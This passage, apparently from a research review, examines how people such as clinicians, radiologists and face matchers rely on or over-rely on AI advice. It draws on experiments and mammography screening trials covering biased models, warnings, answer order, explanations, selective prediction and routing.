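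Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, gave the same questions to 545 people and several algorithms. The task in each question was to decide either whether two photographs showed the same person or which of nine photographs showed the person in a tenth. All the faces in a question had the same gender and a similar skin type, so nobody could answer by ruling out obvious mismatches.

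People and the algorithms built by academic researchers both did better on men and on people with light skin, by similar margins. People also did better when the person in the photograph shared their demographics. The commercial systems made too few errors for a comparison between groups.

Database searches require this same skill, because the candidates look like the suspect and often share the suspect's sex and ethnicity. A white officer comparing a candidate with a Black suspect may therefore find the comparison hard in the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong.

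In the example above, suppose the reviewer is right about only 65% of pairs from group B. The system would then be right in 56% of disagreements about that group, so deferring to it would again be the better policy, although it would give only 70% accuracy. Even when the two agreed about a pair from group B, they would both be wrong 19% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for group A. This error rate would be higher still if they tended to confuse the same strangers.

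These studies don't show how reviewers respond to a biased system's answers. The official tests measured only the software, and the people tested by Dooley and colleagues never saw an algorithm's answer. Few studies have tested conformity to biased advice about faces. Howard and colleagues' experiment in Maryland did not, because its labels were equally unreliable for all faces. Researchers could test this directly by using a system that makes more false matches for one group, recruiting reviewers from several groups, and telling only some of them the system's error rate for each group.

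### An AI with equal accuracy and unequal results

Medicine has better evidence about how bias affects the person using the AI. It shows that a gap between groups can grow even when the AI is equally accurate for both.

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, asked physicians in 39 countries to diagnose skin diseases from single photographs. The main results cover 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians. The physicians gave up to three diagnoses for each photograph and then saw the AI's suggestion. If it was not among their diagnoses, they could ignore it, add it to the list or make it their leading diagnosis. Afterwards they learned the right answer.

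Without the AI, dermatologists included the right disease in their lists 38% of the time and generalists 19%. Both groups of doctors were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. For generalists who saw mostly or only white patients, the gap was seven points, which suggests that practice matters here as it does with faces. The same disease can look different on light and dark skin. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is typically a red or pink bullseye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin.

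The AI was correct about 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. For the eight main diseases, it raised the share of leading diagnoses that were correct from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among generalists. But it also widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points among generalists, though not significantly among dermatologists.

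Patients with dark skin still benefited from the AI. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin, and without the AI, generalists were about three points less accurate on those than on light skin. Their accuracy would therefore have risen from about 14% to 25% on light skin and from about 11% to 17% on dark skin. Withholding the AI would have kept the gap smaller but made diagnoses worse for everyone, so a hospital would do better to keep the AI and train generalists to recognise disease on dark skin.

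The AI was about equally accurate for both groups, so the wider gap probably came from how generalists used its suggestions. Groh and colleagues propose that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, which would make it harder for them to tell a right suggestion from a wrong one. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

The contrast with dermatologists is also less certain than it looks. The AI's effect on the gap did not differ significantly between the two kinds of physician when the researchers counted only leading diagnoses, but it did when they counted every diagnosis on the list.

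### Models biased on purpose

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would follow a biased model. In their 2023 experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients had respiratory failure. They saw each patient's chest X-ray, symptoms and test results, then estimated how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

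Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Another was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

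| Model's predictions | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps could have exposed the bias. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted bones instead of the lungs, and bone density reveals a person's age. Yet clinicians who saw heatmaps were only about two points more accurate with the biased predictions than those who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out a benefit of up to seven points, but even that would not have made up for the harm from the biased predictions.

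The clinicians had little chance of noticing a pattern, because each saw only three biased predictions. Many also had no reason to look for one. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

Without heatmaps, biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and ordinary ones raised it by 2.9. At those rates, a model could give biased predictions for nearly a fifth of patients and still slightly improve average accuracy. A hospital that checked only the average would approve the model, although clinicians would diagnose the affected patients less accurately than they would without AI.

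### Keeping the AI's errors

People may also keep making a biased AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify invented tissue samples made of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive for a fictitious disease if most of its cells were dark, and for the rest, it was positive if most were light. A supposed AI gave the right answer for every sample except those with 40% dark cells, which it always got wrong. These samples represent a group of patients on whom a real system fails.

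The task was easy, and participants made almost no errors on the samples that the AI got right. In a first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's answers made more errors on the 40% samples than those who worked alone. In two further experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, participants went through two phases:

| Experiment | First phase | Errors on 40% samples | Second phase | Errors on 40% samples |
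|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | With AI | 35% | Without AI | 18% |
| Second | Without AI | 6% | Without AI | 5% |
| Third | With AI | 37% | Without AI | 33% |
| Third | Without AI | 7% | With AI | 37% |

In the second experiment, errors fell by half after the AI was removed but stayed well above those of people who had never used it. In the third experiment, errors barely fell. The 40% samples made up a quarter of the AI phase in the third experiment and a sixth in the second, so participants in the third had seen the AI's mistake more often relative to its correct answers.

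The last row shows that practising alone first did not stop people from accepting the AI's errors. They had classified this kind of sample correctly 93% of the time during practice, but then accepted the AI's wrong answer on more than a third of such samples. In the third experiment, 80.7% of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, so noticing errors was not enough to stop people from following the AI.

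Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors may have lasted because participants needed time to start looking carefully again, or because they had learned a new rule from the AI. Results for samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer, support the second explanation. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five such samples in line with its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it. After using the AI, people may have needed to see fewer dark cells to call a sample positive.

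The second phase took place in the same session, so the experiments can't show whether the bias would last for days. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased in several other tasks. If the same happens to clinicians, a hospital that withdraws a biased system should also check how its staff perform without it, and not use their recent decisions as a measure of unaided accuracy.

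### What warnings can do

In three later experiments with the same task, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested whether a warning before the task would help. The figures are errors on the samples for which the AI was always wrong:

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI's errors | Errors with AI | Errors after AI was gone |
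|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| First | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| Second | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| Third | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| Third | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| Third | The same warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

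The researchers recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. The first experiment, with 175 students, only weakly supports this. People who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who read nothing, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI phase. They did not differ significantly from people who read that 80% were correct.

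The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, which had 198 people. In the third, which had 243, it made almost no difference while the AI was present. Afterwards, the unwarned group's errors differed significantly from those of people who had never used the AI, while the warned group's did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment is weak evidence that the warning prevented lasting bias.

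These results look more encouraging than those of Peters and Scharlau, whose participants performed worse when told to stay sceptical. The results may differ because anyone who looked carefully at a tissue sample could see the right answer, so doubting the AI did no harm when it was right. Doubt is likely to do more harm when the images are harder to judge.

None of the warnings identified the samples on which the AI failed, so participants could not tell from them when to doubt it. The Home Office says that after the tests of the police database software, forces reissued training and guidance reminding users of the existing checks. Forces could also give officers the false match rates for each group, so that an officer reviewing a possible match for a Black woman knows how much more often the software returns false matches for Black women.

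## What people are shown, and in what order

A hospital or border agency may be unable to make its AI more accurate, but it can change what staff see and when. It can ask staff to give their own answer before they see the AI's, show them an explanation of the AI's answer, or hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *appropriate reliance* as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. A change that makes people reject more of the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong, doesn't achieve this, because it reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

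### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's should prevent this, and it gives them a reason to study the image properly.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers, then saw the AI's output and could revise. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle marked scores of 60% or more.

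Radiologists who saw the triangle from the start reported 48% of the findings that scored just above 60%, but only 20% of those just below. Those who answered before seeing the AI's output reported 40% and 25%. They changed almost nothing after seeing it, so most of their 15-point gap must reflect real differences between the X-rays. The triangle probably accounts for the other 13 points of the first group's 28-point gap.

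Answering first therefore prevented anchoring on the AI, but the radiologists then stuck to their own answers, revising only about 5% of those that the AI contradicted. Judging by the study's totals, the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of those disagreements, where "right" means matching the majority opinion of earlier radiologists. Final accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone scored 94%. Answering first did not take noticeably longer, but those who did found the AI less useful.

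In face matching, answering first had the opposite effect. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people judge pairs of faces with a real system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one part of the experiment, the system's answer appeared together with the faces. In another, participants answered first and saw the system's answer only if it contradicted theirs. These accuracy figures are calculated from the researchers' totals:

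| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 89% | 74% |
| Final answer, advice shown only after a disagreement | 96% | 62% |
| Advice shown with the faces | 94% | 72% |

People who answered before seeing the advice gained more when it was right and lost more when it was wrong, so they were relying on the system more. Overall accuracy was 93.2% when people answered first and 92.3% when the advice came with the faces, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

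Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance fell from 2.1% of all decisions to 0.9% when people answered before seeing the system's advice. The 0.9% leaves out pairs on which a person had already made the same mistake as the system and so never saw its advice. Including them raises the figure to 2.8%. Each participant saw only about three wrong answers from the system in each part of the experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

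The results might be opposite because the order matters less than whether the design makes people look again at a disagreement. The face matchers saw a message about one specific answer and had to decide again. The veterinary radiologists saw the AI's output for all 33 findings at once and could move on without reconsidering any of them.

Another option is to let people ask for advice. In a separate experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could request the system's answer, and did so for about a quarter of the pairs. They were more likely to follow advice they had requested, but they missed correct advice on the other pairs, and their overall accuracy did not change reliably.

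A hospital might still want its doctors to make an independent assessment before seeing the AI's output, because patients seem to prefer it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician had done this.

### Explanations that persuade

In the experiment with deliberately biased models, heatmaps made little difference, even though they could have helped people judge the AI's answers by showing what those answers were based on.

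Language models can now write explanations in ordinary sentences. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested these on 623 members of the public, who judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI gave the right answer for ten of the photographs. All participants saw its answer and confidence, and most also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed by with the AI's help:

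| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The language model's explanations raised overall accuracy the most, but only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. They made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, but no better at telling which ones to accept.

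This is unsurprising, because the language model received the AI's answer and wrote reasons for it, whether or not the answer was right. When the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, the language model cited the mole's mismatched halves, a real warning sign of melanoma that some harmless moles also have. Its instructions may also have encouraged a confident tone. A system that gave reasons both for and against the answer might do better.

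Xu and colleagues ran a harder version with 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease in each photograph. Without AI, the physicians' leading diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With AI, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. The bare answer helped them most and the language model's explanations least, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI's wrong answers hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers attributed to the physicians' expertise.

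However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose. If they would have been right on about 11.5% of the photographs that the AI got wrong, even complete deference could have lowered that figure by only 11.5 points, whereas the public started at about 70%. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence, because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more. The language model's explanations also helped the physicians match their confidence to their accuracy better than they did without AI.

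### Who defers, and whether order matters to them

Xu and colleagues also tried to identify people who defer to AI whatever it says. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were wrong about every photograph that the AI was wrong about. Deferential members of the public had been less accurate than the rest before seeing the AI's answers (65.8% compared with 72.5%), which suggests that AI most easily misleads the people who most need help.

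This definition does not separate deference from lack of skill. Someone who is right 70% of the time and ignores the AI still has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of misjudging both of the photographs that the AI got wrong. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI has roughly a 74% chance of being classed as deferential. Less accurate people would therefore be more likely to count as deferential even if nobody deferred.

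The same problem weakens the results on order. Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and half saw it first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ reliably between the two orders, for the public or for physicians. Among the public, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with language-model explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, but their results only weakly support this.

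### Explanations and attitudes in mammography

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested both explanations and attitudes to AI. In the study, 92 radiologists used BI-RADS to grade both breasts on 15 mammograms, and saw a suggested grade for each breast. They believed the suggestions came from a real AI, but the researchers had chosen them and made 8 of the 30 wrong.

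In the first part, some radiologists could see only the suggested grade. Others could also open a heatmap, and a third group could open the heatmap and a chart showing how features such as the shape of a mass had supposedly contributed to the grade. In the second part, everyone had all this information, but some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both.

Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference to the radiologists' errors. They chose the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Overall they were right 64% of the time, but would have been right 73% of the time if they had copied every suggestion.

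Participants opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, often before looking at the suggested grade. But they looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the chart would have helped if they had used it.

The heatmaps were also poorly suited to exposing these errors. A senior radiologist had drawn them to show the areas most likely to be abnormal. Most of the wrong suggestions were off by a single grade, and a heatmap can mark the right area without showing whether it should be graded 3 or 4. The study could also have missed modest effects because it had only 92 radiologists across seven groups.

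Explanations probably help most when people can check them. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. If someone can't tell whether a mole's border is irregular, an explanation that says it is irregular gives them another claim to accept. Checking also takes effort, and *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) notes that people often rely on quick rules of thumb instead. Designs that force people to think can reduce over-reliance but make a system less convenient to use.

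### When the AI gives no answer

A system could hide the answers that are likely to be wrong, instead of helping people to spot them. Engineers call this selective prediction. They usually estimate its benefits by assuming that when the system gives no answer, people decide just as they would without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw nine cases, with a chest X-ray, test results and medical history, and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the rest, the message "the model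 defers to you" replaced predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong, along with a few correct ones.

The results cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was one of those chosen for withholding:

| | Treatment accuracy | Missed cases | Unnecessary treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Inaccurate predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Inaccurate predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

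Withholding the wrong predictions reduced unnecessary treatment almost to its level without AI. But clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, the same share as when they saw the wrong predictions. Delayed antibiotics can be more dangerous than unnecessary ones, so a hospital could make fewer errors overall and still harm patients.

The missing answer seems to have influenced clinicians much as an answer would. By Bayes' rule, the effect it should have depends on when the clinician expects the system to stay silent:

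odds of disease after no answer = odds before × P(no answer | disease) / P(no answer | no disease)

Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 50% chance of pneumonia, and expects the system to give no answer for 20% of patients with pneumonia and 40% of patients without it. If the system gives no answer, the odds of pneumonia halve and its probability drops to 33%. This inference would be sensible with a system that usually flags a disease when it detects one. For instance, a mammography system that draws no box has found nothing above its threshold.

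In this experiment, though, the clinicians had to confirm before starting that they understood a missing prediction did not mean the AI thought the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have misunderstood this anyway, and that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the missing ones. For example, a clinician who sees "heart failure: likely" has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop considering pneumonia.

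Practice with such systems might help. Among clinicians who had used decision support tools at work, the share of cases missed was only 2 percentage points higher when predictions were withheld than when they worked without AI, compared with 13 points higher among clinicians who had never used such tools at work. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. Results could also be worse in clinics, because a real system cannot identify which of its predictions are wrong and would have to use its own uncertainty to decide which to withhold.

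### Sending each case to a person or the machine

With selective prediction, the clinician still makes every decision. A routing system lets the AI decide some cases alone, so nobody has to choose whether to accept its answer in those cases.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed a system with two thresholds. If a mammogram's score is below the lower threshold, the AI classifies it as normal. If the score is above the upper one, the radiologist gets a warning that the mammogram is suspicious. The radiologist judges mammograms with scores in between without seeing the AI's answer.

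The researchers simulated this on about 83,000 past mammograms from two German screening sites. A single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%, compared with 84.6% and 91.3% for the AI alone. The routing system correctly classified 63% of the mammograms as normal without a radiologist. It also improved on the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, which is possible because an AI that is less accurate on average can still be more accurate on the cases it classifies with high confidence.

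Google DeepMind (2023) described a similar system called CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to use an AI's reading and when to defer to clinicians. In a simulation with British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without increasing the share of cancers missed.

Leibig and colleagues assumed in these simulations that radiologists would accept every warning and judge the remaining mammograms exactly as they had originally. That assumption failed in the experiment with 259 clinicians. The system would also change the mix of mammograms that radiologists see. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI removes 63% of the mammograms, nearly all of them normal, about 16 in 1,000 of the remaining women have it. Radiologists who know this might look harder and recall more women. They might also miss fewer cancers, because the disease would be less rare.

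Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, added a third option. For each possible condition on a chest X-ray, their system could assign the decision to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who could see the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues considered the same three choices for their radiologists. On 324 X-rays with real readings, Sun, Strong and Noble's system reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for the AI alone, 91.9% for radiologists alone and 92.3% for radiologists with AI. A system with only the first two options was no more accurate than the AI alone.

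This gain is hard to explain. The system did just as well when it was given only the condition in question and no information about the X-ray. It then applied a fixed rule to each of 14 conditions, such as always letting the AI decide about fractures. Such rules could remove two-thirds of the errors only if radiologists with AI made almost no mistakes on the conditions that both the AI and unaided radiologists find hardest. Sun and colleagues also had to merge several radiologists' readings into one hypothetical reader, so the result needs to be confirmed with individual radiologists.

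The best choice also depends on how good the AI is. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, recommends hiding a weak AI's output, showing a moderately good AI's output, and letting a strong AI decide alone.

### Better judgement or just less acceptance

Most of these designs exchange one kind of error for the other. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on *a*, the AI's accuracy:

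change in overall accuracy = a × change when the AI is right + (1 − a) × change when it is wrong

The last column of this table shows the accuracy at which each change would start to help, or stop helping, if people's behaviour stayed the same:

| Change | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Improves overall accuracy if the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary radiologists answer first | −2 points | +4 points | less than 67% of the time |
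| Face matchers answer first and see only contradictory advice | +1.7 points | −9.3 points | more than 85% of the time |
| Members of the public see a language model's explanation | +4.8 points | −6.5 points | more than 58% of the time |

The first row uses only findings on which radiologists usually agree, and its differences are small enough to be due to chance. The table also treats all errors as equally serious.

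Answering before seeing the AI's advice merely lowered acceptance among the veterinary radiologists, and showing advice only on request seems to have done the same among the face matchers. Explanations from a language model raised acceptance among the public. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found the same trade-off in fact-checking. People relied too much on an AI's verdict when it came with reasons or a confidence figure. Showing them only search results, or a debate between two sides, misled them less but also helped them less when the AI was right.

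A measure can reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance only if it affects wrong answers more than right ones. Withholding likely errors does this, because people still see most of the right answers. It is the only measure here that clearly removed part of the harm from wrong answers while preserving most of the help from right ones. Its weakness is the missed cases. Routing could avoid the problem in cases that the AI decides alone, but the evidence so far comes from simulations. Notices about updates and warnings about bias could also affect wrong answers more than right ones if they identified where the AI is likely to fail, such as on a particular group of patients or type of scan.

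## AI readings in clinics and screening programmes

Researchers have mostly tried selective prediction and routing in experiments and simulations, but hospitals already use other AI systems to read real mammograms. Several large trials have recorded how often radiologists act on the AI's answer in screening, where cancer is rare and a wrong decision can harm a patient.

### Older software in American clinics

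Computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that marks suspicious spots, once looked just as promising. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that engineers specified in advance which shapes, sizes and textures CAD should detect, whereas newer systems learn these from examples. US regulators cleared CAD for mammography in the late 1990s, and clinics adopted it widely after early studies suggested that it made radiologists more accurate. Large-scale data from routine practice later showed no improvement, and in 2007 Fenton and colleagues linked CAD to worse performance. According to *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, CAD increased recalls and did not improve cancer detection enough.

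False marks were probably part of the problem. Warren and colleagues cite a British study in which CAD made 1.59 false marks per woman. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 1,590 false marks, and only about six of the women would have cancer. A radiologist would have had good reason to learn to dismiss nearly every mark, but could easily have dismissed some correct ones too. Google's newer system made only 0.12 false marks per healthy woman.

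### What each arrangement asks people to accept

Clinics can add an AI to the reading of mammograms in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What a person has to accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | Marks the mammogram before a radiologist reads it | Each mark, and the absence of marks elsewhere |
| Second reader | Reads separately from one radiologist | At arbitration, recalls that only the AI proposed |
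| Additional reader | Flags mammograms that two people have judged normal | A suspicion that two colleagues did not share |
| Triage | Sorts mammograms by risk | The idea that a low-risk mammogram needs less scrutiny |
| On-screen aid | Shows marks or scores while a radiologist reads | Each mark or score, often before forming an opinion |

An AI that works separately cannot distract the first radiologist, but it gives the arbitrators more readings to reject. When Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with AI, the share of women whose mammograms went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other.

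In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes an institution where ten radiologists use AI as an on-screen aid. The radiologist reading the mammogram makes the final decision without arbitration, so no colleague routinely catches an AI error the radiologist has accepted.

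### When the first reader is an AI

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested the first arrangement. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could keep or delete the first reader's marks, or add their own. The first reader was an AI for about half of the readings and one of five other radiologists for the rest. The second readers knew whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist only half the time.

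The second readers' odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. Yet final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%).

The second readers had more errors to correct when the AI read first. The AI alone was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the average first radiologist. The researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms than they did. If second readers corrected a third of their colleagues' errors, doubling the odds of correction would mean correcting half of the AI's. For every 100 breasts, about 10 of a colleague's 15.5 errors would remain uncorrected, compared with 13 of the AI's 26.

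The study's totals make it hard to say how much the second readers improved on the first. They imply that first readers were right only 75% of the time overall, which is too low if the AI was right 74.0% of the time and the radiologists 84.5%.

Knowing the first reader's identity seemed to help second readers, who made corrections in 19.1% of cases when they knew it and 13.6% when they did not. They had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, so they had some basis for doubting it. Their extra scrutiny caught more of the AI's errors, but they also dismissed 13 cancers that it had correctly marked, and none that a colleague had marked.

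### What a test full of cancers does to radiologists

Readers may be unusually alert in a test where more than a third of the women have cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined this with mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists shared the reading, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers compared their decisions with those made when the women were originally screened:

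| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists would have recalled 124 of the 379 healthy women, whereas the original radiologists had recalled 6. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the test and began to require less evidence to recall a woman. These radiologists also lacked the women's earlier mammograms, which may have made harmless spots harder to recognise.

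The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, and when the radiologists saw its output, their sensitivity and specificity moved closer to the AI's. In their individual readings, they changed 168 answers from suspicious to normal and only 6 the other way. About a third of the 168 changes were for women with cancer. After discussing the flagged cases, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it.

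That net loss of 23 cancers, which looks like over-reliance, may be a poor guide to what happens in clinics. The test had made the radiologists unusually suspicious, and the AI's readings reassured them, whereas radiologists in a real programme already recall few women. Some answers would also have changed on a second reading without AI, but the researchers did not test for this.

### Warnings in live screening

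Studies have recorded what happened when an AI flagged a case during real screening. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) describes a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram. Any mammogram that at least one of the three flagged went to a consensus discussion. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Scotland in which staff took another look when an AI flagged a woman whom routine double reading had not recalled.

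The German PRAIM study used the two-threshold system that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report that the system showed a warning only after a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious mammogram to be normal.

The Swedish row covers mammograms that only the AI had flagged:

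| Study | AI warnings | Women recalled | Cancers found | Warnings that led to a cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0% |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8% |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 541 (24.2%) | 204 | 9.1% |

Most warnings in all three countries therefore led to no recall. Radiologists acted on them most often in Germany, where warnings were rarer and about ten times as likely to lead to a diagnosis. This suggests that people follow an AI more when its warnings are more often right, although the arrangements also differed between the countries. Even in Germany, radiologists accepted only 48% of the warnings, whereas Leibig and colleagues' simulation had them accept all of them. About half of the women whose warnings were accepted were then recalled after the consensus discussion.

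The Swedish panels seem to have been harder to convince when the AI raised the suspicion. They recalled 14.2% of women flagged by a single radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. The panels also recalled 57.2% of women flagged by both radiologists, but 38.6% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, although cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled from the latter group.

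These figures don't prove that the panels rejected too many warnings. If the panels recalled only the women with the most convincing AI warnings, we should expect a high share of those women to have cancer. To judge the panels' decisions, we would also need to know how many of the 1,800 women they did not recall had cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers planned to examine this once enough time had passed. Eisemann and colleagues plan to do the same for the 1,156 warnings that German radiologists rejected.

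Warren and colleagues already knew which women had later developed cancer. The AI or the first human reader had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, but arbitration reduced this share to 8.8%. With two human readers, the share fell from 15.4% to 5.9%. Arbitration thus removed most of the AI's advantage in finding these cancers early.

Some of these rejections were reasonable given what the arbitrators saw. In about half of the cancers where they overruled the AI, it had not marked the right place or had marked only one of several tumours. Radiologists could also compare each mammogram with earlier ones, which Google's system did not analyse. In the Scottish study, reviewers cited the lack of notable change since the last mammogram as the reason for 53.6% of their decisions not to recall.

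### Reassurance in live screening

A wrong "normal" reading is harder to study than a wrong warning, because missed cancers can go undetected for years. In the German study, the AI tagged 59% of mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on mammograms with neither a tag nor a warning. Some of this difference is reasonable, since the tagged mammograms were probably easier to read.

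Radiologists did not accept every "normal" tag. They sent 8,032 of the tagged mammograms to a consensus discussion, which led to 1,905 recalls. Overruling the tag was usually a mistake, but it led to cancer diagnoses for 20 women. That is about one in 95 of these recalls, compared with one in seven for the AI group as a whole.

The study's figures are also slight evidence that radiologists relied too much on the AI. Radiologists in the AI group found 13 cancers per 100,000 tagged mammograms. Radiologists in the control group, who read mammograms without the AI's help, found 23 per 100,000 among those it tagged. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in tagged mammograms instead of 20.

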